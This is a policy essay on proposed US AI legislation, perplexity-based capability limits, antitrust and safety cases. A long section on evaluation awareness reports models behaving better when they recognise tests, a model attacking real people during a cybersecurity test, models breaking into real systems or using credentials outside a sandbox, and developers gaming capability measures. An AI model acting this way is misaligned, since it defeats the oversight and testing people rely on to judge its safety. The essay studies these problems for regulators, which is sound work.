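Under the draft, the Commerce Department's testing centre could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. These bounds would limit how fast a company's models improved or what the company used to improve them, such as chips. The centre could also make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

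Much depends on how "meaningful" is defined. If a person had to approve every change to the training code, an engineer could comply by approving one a minute without understanding any of them. A rule requiring a named person to approve each training run above a certain size would cover fewer decisions, but an inspector could compare the approvals with records of what the chips had done.

The draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wants evaluators to have the access of an employee, and he reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company has begun working with some. Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, but a company could not withdraw from the one in the draft.

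Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under strict liability, Hugging Face could have claimed the costs of the July intrusion from OpenAI without proving that OpenAI had run its tests carelessly. Liability would slow research only indirectly, by making hasty tests more expensive. A developer would owe nothing under this rule for a model that doubled the speed of research and harmed no third party.

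The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost as soon as the bill became law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this as a targeted power for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, and until then officials could order a company to stop but not to slow down. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, although a new regulator does need time to hire people and write standards. The EU began enforcing the AI Act's rules for models two years after the Act entered into force.

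### Measuring progress by predicting text

Limiting the growth of capabilities requires a numerical measure of capability. Benchmark scores are a poor choice because they become uninformative as models approach full marks. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

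Suppose the test text is "the kettle is hot" and each word is one token. Before each word, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The table shows the probability that each of two invented models gives to the word that actually follows.

| Next word | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| kettle | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| is | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| hot | 0.25 | 0.5 |
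| All four multiplied together | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |

There are four tokens, so the perplexity is 1 divided by the fourth root of the product. The older model's perplexity of 4 means it is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, which they call log-perplexity or loss. It is 1.39 for the older model and 0.69 for the newer one, and lower is better.

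Developers measure perplexity on the base model, at the end of pre-training. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but writes that he does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. One possible milestone would be finding a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

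*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year. A developer would take 11 months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.7 to 0.68 at the old rate, and 47 days at the new one.

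Given these figures, much would depend on the bound an official chose. If the new rate lasted for the draft's 18-month delay, log-perplexity would fall by 0.234, a drop that would take more than ten years at the old rate. The recent trend is based on less than a year of data and may not last, particularly since some of any text is unpredictable and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

### Anthropic's reply

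Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work on shared measures. But he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards good outputs. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out two problems from Kaplan's post. Such a limit would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the time gained to find better ways to train models.

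There is good evidence that models can improve a great deal without a better base model. Lorica cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models. Among those with equally good base models, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

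Any slowdown from a cap on pre-training perplexity might not last. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's base models may already be good enough for a developer to produce a superhuman AI researcher by post-training alone. That system could then build more capable models without breaking the cap.

A developer can also game perplexity in either direction. In the example above, suppose the newer model's developer splits "kettle" into two tokens, "ket" and "tle", and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The whole word still has a probability of 0.25, so the model predicts it exactly as well as before. But there are now five tokens, so the perplexity falls from 2 to 1.74. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than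 OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. An auditor could correct for this by measuring loss per character on a shared text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble.

A company subject to a cap has a reason to make its model look less capable than it is. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one, so auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

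Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as part of a wider scheme, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They may well be right, since a flawed limit that auditors can correct would restrain companies more than any limit in force today. Perplexity seems better suited to triggering a review than to proving a model is safe to build. Legislators should also be wary of how loosely companies describe such limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, calls for limits that can rise as safeguards improve. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, reads this as a way of having no limits at all.

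### Counting chips and limiting ideas

A regulator could avoid measuring capability by limiting inputs, most obviously computing power, which officials can meter. But better methods would weaken a fixed cap, just as they weaken the training thresholds. If the computation a given model needs halved each year, the regulator would have to halve the cap each year to keep capabilities level, and it would have to measure how fast methods were improving to know that halving was the right adjustment. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

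Regulators cannot count ideas as they occur to researchers. A better training method may fit on a single page of notes and save as much computation as a new data centre provides. Limits on finished models may also leave companies with a growing stock of unused discoveries. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone could steal these discoveries, or that a company could use them to make very fast progress once the limit was relaxed or broken. They would therefore also restrict research into better pre-training methods.

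Researchers need chips to test their ideas, which gives a regulator some indirect control. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and experimental computation matter equally, halving the computation would cut output to about 71% of its former level (the square root of a half), and the company could make up the difference by doubling its labour. That would mean hiring if the researchers were human, but if they were AIs it would mean running more copies of a model, which also takes chips. A cap on all the computation a company uses for research would therefore be harder to escape as AI does more of the research.

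Time is another input that an inspector can check. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If a developer finished a new model every 60 days and could do nothing useful during the wait, each cycle would take 74 days and progress would slow by about a fifth. In practice the developer would keep using older models during the wait, so the effect would be smaller.

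### The precedent of dangerous pathogens

The US government has been trying since 2014 to restrict experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately made versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities.

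The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It initially stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the work was useful. For example, ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers who wanted to test treatments had to adapt either the virus or the mouse.

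The government spent three years developing a better definition, with public meetings, an expert board and a commissioned risk assessment of about a thousand pages. The 2017 rules replaced the list of viruses with a description of an experiment's expected result. An experiment needed special review if officials expected it to create or use an enhanced version of a pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. Funding agencies decided which projects met this description and referred only a handful for review.

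Officials also had to predict the results of experiments. NIH decided that a grant to EcoHealth Alliance for work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan did not need the special review. As a precaution, it told the group to report any altered virus that grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than expected and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. A regulator who approves AI experiments would face the same difficulty, since even Pachocki cannot predict what the next models will do.

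A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to pause federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. His order defined this as research that could have significant consequences for society and could lead to any of seven outcomes, including resistance to treatments, a wider range of hosts and the revival of an extinct pathogen. This definition is wide enough to cover some routine studies of drug resistance.

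US rules on risky pathogen research worked mainly through federal funding. In 2022, researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an earlier strain of the coronavirus. When NIH asked why nobody had consulted it, the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself. In a 2025 order, Trump told officials to devise a strategy for overseeing research done without federal funding, and to propose legislation if they lacked the power to carry out that strategy.

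A rule tied to grants would hardly affect frontier developers, which get their money from investors and customers. The SAFE AI Act would bind them directly, but it could not copy the biologists' definition, because enhancing pathogens is a small part of virology, while most research at an AI company aims to give models new or stronger abilities. Officials would have to forbid most of the company's work or decide how much progress to allow, and the draft's limits on growth do the latter.

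### Whether code is speech

Companies could challenge a limit on research under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The best-known precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley. The government treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to publish it online. Bernstein sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking.

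The Bernstein case is weaker authority than its reputation suggests. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

Supporters of a limit can reply that code also makes machines do things, and that the state can regulate what machines do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it. The court applied a less demanding test to rules aimed at what code does, requiring that they serve a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and not burden much more speech than necessary.

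A cap on the size of training runs would probably pass this test, because it limits the use of chips and leaves everyone free to describe how to train a model. So would a rule that a person must approve each run. A ban on publishing better training methods would be much more likely to fail, since it would stop researchers from sharing their findings. Limits on research inside a company fall in between. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the Constitution protects experiments themselves, but the government already restricts experiments on people and on dangerous pathogens. Congress would run the least legal risk if it limited the chips used to test new methods but not discussion of them.

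### Banning superintelligence, or limiting nothing

Some proposals go further than bounds on growth. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Representative Ro Khanna plans a narrower law. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties.

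Advocates of a ban argue that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system much more capable than people does what they want, and that a mistake might be impossible to correct. Successive limits assume that developers will recognise the last safe step before going further, but they may not if dangerous abilities appear suddenly.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work out what enforcing a ban would require. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient methods, because each improvement reduces the number of chips a violator needs. Their reasoning is consistent, but it means a ban would reach far beyond a few large companies. The First Amendment objection would be strongest against the restriction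 on publishing.

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that if AI is slowed down, people will die whom it could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. As a rough calculation, if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a limit that delayed it by six months would lead to three million deaths. But with eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than that in expectation if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points.

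Anyone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility will find that a low bar, even without counting future generations. But a delay might not reduce the risk, and could increase it if a less careful developer took the lead. Partly for this reason, Amodei supports speed limits but opposes a halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

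Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that American limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. That is plausible while Chinese companies are behind, but the effect would be smaller if they caught up. The argument supports a temporary slowdown better than a permanent American ban, which would need other countries to join.

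### Why companies want a law

More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. Their employers could in principle slow down together without waiting for Congress, but competition law makes that risky. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers accused the companies of an illegal agreement and cited company leaders' public support for slowing development.

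American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. The subscribers would have to prove an agreement, and executives who express similar opinions in public have not necessarily made one. If they had, good intentions would be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its members had to refuse competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

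"Common limits" therefore carry antitrust risk. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that each laboratory could adopt individually, which is legally safer than a joint promise. But if several companies discussed a figure and then all adopted it, a plaintiff would have stronger evidence of an agreement than a few public statements. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

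A law would largely remove the problem, because each company would be obeying the government and wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals. Competitors are also generally allowed to lobby for such a law together, since the courts treat petitioning the government as protected activity. For the companies to be safe, officials would have to set the limits or at least approve them, rather than leave them to the companies.

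A developer that slows down alone also puts itself at a disadvantage. Landymore reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Its rivals could continue their work in the meantime. A legal limit would impose the same delay on all of them.

Companies may still prefer the limit that suits their position. Suppose one developer has reached a log-perplexity of 0.70 and a rival is at 0.74. If the law let each improve by 0.02 a year, after two years the rival would be at 0.70 and the leader at 0.66. If the law instead forbade anyone to go below 0.70, the rival would catch up and the leader would lose its advantage in pre-training. A leading company that asks Congress for a speed limit may sincerely want more time for safety, but the limit would also protect its lead.

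## Testing a model that may know it is being tested: rules under opacity

Release approval and capability limits both depend on tests, and by late 2026 leading models often recognised when they were being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, or test awareness, meaning that a model's reasoning or internal activity represents the situation as a test. The term does not imply that the model is conscious. Evaluation awareness matters to the law because models are opaque. A regulator who can't predict a model's behaviour from its weights has to observe that behaviour instead, and what the regulator observes may occur only in tests.

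### The assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

Before the release, Anthropic ran an automated behavioural audit, in which AI investigators put the model through many invented situations. Anthropic then checked the transcripts for test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique by the LessWrong writer cheema (2026), describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings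 connected test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Anthropic also placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. Anthropic rated the new model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but conceded that it voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the rating.

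The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and published its findings on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute's alignment tests check whether a model does what its developer intends when it has an opportunity to do something else. In tests of earlier Claude models, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6. In the new tests, UK AISI found that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation 96% of the time.

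The 96% and the 43% come from different tests and measure different things. A model may consider whether it is in a test without reaching a conclusion, and even if it concludes that it is, it may not behave differently. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. In UK AISI's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts, and OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026).

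### Why a good result counts for less

Passing a test is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would have been likely to fail. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models would do serious harm in real use, and that the 900 safe ones always pass. If the unsafe models can't tell the test from real work, perhaps 80 of them fail and 20 pass. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to 20 in 920, or about 2%. But if the unsafe models usually recognise the test and behave well in it, perhaps 95 of them pass. A pass then lowers the chance only to 95 in 995, or about 9.5%, so the regulator learns almost nothing from it.

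*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some direct evidence that behaviour changes in this way. The pseudonymous researcher gave models a task on which they tended to cheat, then added one line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The study took a few days and used one unusual task, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference, so the size of the effect may not be the same in other situations. Still, an official who saw only the labelled version could have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating on this task by a factor of about five. Even the 34% isn't necessarily the rate in ordinary use, since the model may have suspected a test without the label.

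The same doubt applies to Anthropic's sandbox result. The fall from 39% to 3.1% could have come from successful training or from the model getting better at spotting sandboxes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI had already disagreed in October over which of these explained the better behaviour of Mythos 5's successors.

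When a model may know it is being tested, bad results remain more informative than good ones. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A law could likewise let a failed test block a release without letting a passed test justify one.

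### Ten thousand clean tests

Even a model that never recognises a test could pass a great many of them and still fail often in use. Suppose the model fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

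Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a tester would see no failures in n tests less than 5% of the time. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized among them in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

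The table applies the rule to a model that people use a billion times a day.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures a day that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. Most failures would also be trivial. But 10,000 clean tests are far too few if the failure is helping someone make a pathogen. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, a developer would have to test the model as many times as the whole world uses it in three days.

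The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If a developer runs each of 100 scenarios 100 times, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 10,000 runs count as only 100 tests and the limit is 3%. UK AISI has acknowledged that its tests cover a limited number of scenarios.

It also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and the limit is meaningless if they don't. Suppose a model recognises 96% of 10,000 tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only the other 400 tests are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. If it passes all 400, the limit is 3/400, or 0.75%, which allows 7.5 million failures a day. If the model recognises every test, 10,000 passes are compatible with any failure rate in real use, and another million passes wouldn't change that. Mythos 5.2 may be nothing like this imaginary model, but nobody can determine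 that from the number of passes.

A legal pass mark would therefore be another misspecified rule, like the training threshold. A developer could meet it by training models that are good at recognising tests, perhaps without meaning to.

### What interpretability could establish

Researchers can use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to check whether its good behaviour depends on recognising the test. They look for patterns of internal activity that accompany a particular idea, such as "this is a test", and then suppress them. If the model then behaves worse, some of its earlier good behaviour probably depended on those patterns. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, considers this combination perhaps the most innovative part of Anthropic's assessment of the first Mythos model. Suppression made that model's behaviour slightly worse.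 In the later Opus 4.7, it increased deception by more than it had in earlier models.

Such methods can also show that a model's written reasoning leaves something out. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of test awareness that the model did not always state. When the model took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, the company's analyses indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive". This evidence is useful in court because it makes it harder for a developer to argue that its model misunderstood the task, and courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it.

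Nobody could use the same methods in 2026 to show that a model had no dangerous tendencies, because researchers can search only for patterns that somebody has thought of, and there is no complete list. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common, and models' covert capabilities stronger, than the company believes. In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, published the essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, though he still thought the field worth pursuing as one safeguard among several.

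The measurements for Mythos 5.2 also have a narrower gap. The 43% figure measures how often test awareness affected a choice, but cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, it changed the model's behaviour. Awareness might have made the model more careful in some cases and less careful in others, where it assumed nothing was at stake. Anthropic made such estimates for earlier models, so a regulator could reasonably ask for one here.

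An American federal court might not admit a measurement of a model's test awareness as evidence. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence consider whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is and whether other experts accept it. The error rate is difficult to establish here because nobody has an independent record of what the model registered. Researchers can partly address this by training a model to have a hidden flaw and checking whether a method finds it, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

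### What auditors get to see

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, failed. Four teams are a small sample, and the result doesn't show how much the weights and the data each helped.

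It fits an argument that Stephen Casper and colleagues made a year earlier in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Casper also co-wrote the study of internal use described above. An auditor with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. There are so many possible inputs that the auditor can test only a tiny fraction of them, and that sample may be misleading. With white-box access, which includes the weights and internal activity, an auditor can search much more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, look for knowledge the model doesn't normally reveal, and briefly retrain the model to see what emerges. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the training methods, the data and the developer's own test results. To limit leaks, they suggested providing access on the company's premises or through controlled connections.

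Access has improved since then, but unevenly. The table compares three reviews of Anthropic by METR staff in the autumn of 2026.

| Review | What METR's staff could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of Mythos 5.2 | Remote access to the model, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher | Could review and edit the text |
| August risk report, section on misalignment | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
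| Speed of AI research | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Could remove any non-public information, and removed much of it |

For the first of these, METR (2026) had the model's inputs and outputs and whatever else Anthropic chose to tell it, which is close to the black-box audit that Casper and colleagues criticised. The second gave no access to a model. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and expect different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators. The EU's code provides for deeper access only where appropriate for assessing the risk.

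Wider access can lead a company to check its own work as it prepares records for an auditor, however skilled the auditor is. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, that its search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth intrusion, from January.

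### What each duty requires someone to know

Opacity makes some legal duties almost impossible to enforce and hardly affects others, depending on what someone must know to judge whether a developer has complied.

| Duty | What someone has to know | Who could establish it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights, keep records, admit inspectors | Facts about the company's computers, files and staff | A competent security auditor |
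| Report what a model has done | That it happened | Anyone with complete records and the means to search them |
| Keep a model below a capability limit | The most the model can do | Expert testers, with considerable doubt |
| Release only a model that is safe or controllable | What it will do in situations nobody has tried | Nobody |

An auditor can check who has access to a model's weights without understanding them. Keeping records requires even less knowledge, because a company can store a transcript before knowing why anyone will need it. After finding the fourth intrusion, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed, and the search found no further cases of similar severity. If the records are intact, somebody else can repeat the search using a different model,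 which could help answer the objection that a company is using one of its models to check the others.

A model's opacity affects security to some extent, because the EU's code treats the model itself as a possible insider threat and its abilities are uncertain. But an auditor can still check whether security measures are in place.

Capability limits are harder to test. Testers can prove that a model is able to do something by getting it to do it, but a failed attempt may only mean that they didn't find the right approach, or that the model did less than it could. Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. UK AISI has studied models that cheat in capability tests, and when it asked them afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, the same model sometimes called its conduct acceptable and sometimes unacceptable.

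A law might ban models that can carry out AI research entirely by themselves. METR was "uncertain" whether Mythos 5.2 could do this, but thought it unlikely. An official could ask for more tests, but would eventually have to decide how much doubt the law allowed.

In one of Anthropic's biology tests, teams of experts worked on demanding tasks with the model's help, and graders estimated how long the experts would have taken to reproduce the results without it. The estimate was 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what number would have changed the decision. A statute would need to set that number before the tests began, or the developer could explain away any result.

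A duty to release only safe or controllable models requires knowledge that experts say they lack. UK AISI writes that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that their systems will always behave as intended. A court could still apply a more modest standard, such as reasonable care, because that depends on what a careful developer would have known and done. New York's abandoned ban on releases that create an "unreasonable risk" was closer to this standard than to a requirement to prove safety.

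### Regulating the procedure

One response is to regulate how the company works instead of trying to judge whether the model is safe. Schuett and colleagues recommend this while the risks are poorly understood, and Illinois will also take this approach with its procedural audits.

A procedure that ignores test awareness could give false comfort, because a developer could comply with the law by running 10,000 required tests that its model recognises as tests. Methods available in 2026 make a better procedure possible. The law could require developers to report how often a model recognised each important test, repeat the test while suppressing that awareness, and publish the difference in behaviour. Developers could also compare tests with records of ordinary use, as far as privacy allows. An auditor could check that these steps were followed, even if the auditor could not determine whether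 the model was safe.

If the repeated test shows that behaviour gets much worse, however, a purely procedural law still allows the company to release the model once it has published the result. Procedural rules work best where a bad finding has other consequences, for example because an official can block the release or the company could be sued.

### Making the developer prove it

The alternative is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Most of the laws described so far allow a model to be sold unless someone shows that something is wrong with it. When a model is too opaque for anyone to know whether it is dangerous, the side with the burden of proof loses, so moving the burden to the developer would keep the model off the market.

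The usual instrument is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator lists the hazards and makes a claim about each one, with supporting evidence. The regulator then looks for weaknesses. Belfield's scheme for approving training runs uses the same idea.

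*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument that a developer might make for the safety of an AI model. The developer might argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever it tries to do. If the model is too capable for that, the developer might argue that outside controls, such as monitoring, would stop it. Or the developer might argue that the model is trustworthy and would not cause a catastrophe even if it could. Test awareness most weakens this last argument, which depends on the model continuing to behave well when nobody is checking.

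Anthropic's August report, which covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, is structured like a safety case. It makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would be likely to stop several kinds of harm. Numbering the claims helps a critic see which of them depend on the same evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests have missed a serious flaw, and a 10% chance that monitoring would fail to contain it. If these are independent, the combined risk is 0.5%. But if whatever hid the flaw from the testers would also hide it from the monitors, the risk could be close to 5%. This is a real concern, because Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that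 many of the properties that let monitors catch a model were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the document as a box-ticking exercise. A developer with a finished model and impatient customers would be under similar pressure to assume the model is safe. So the regulator needs staff who can find the gaps in an argument, the right to see the evidence, and the power to refuse approval.

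### Is that a ban?

If nobody can show that a frontier model is safe, a law that requires developers to show it in effect bans frontier models. Some people would welcome a ban, but for everyone else this is a strong objection to the law, particularly since a legislature might pass it without admitting, or even noticing, that it was a ban. The law would also favour models already on the market, which would remain in use although nobody had proved them safe either.

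Society already puts the burden of proof on makers of things that nobody fully understands. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still debate how they work. American law requires a drug company to show, through well-controlled studies, that its product works and is safe enough for its purpose. It doesn't require certainty or an explanation of how the drug works. International guidelines suggest giving a drug meant for long-term use to about 1,500 people in total before approval. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of them suffers could still affect one patient in 500, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval.

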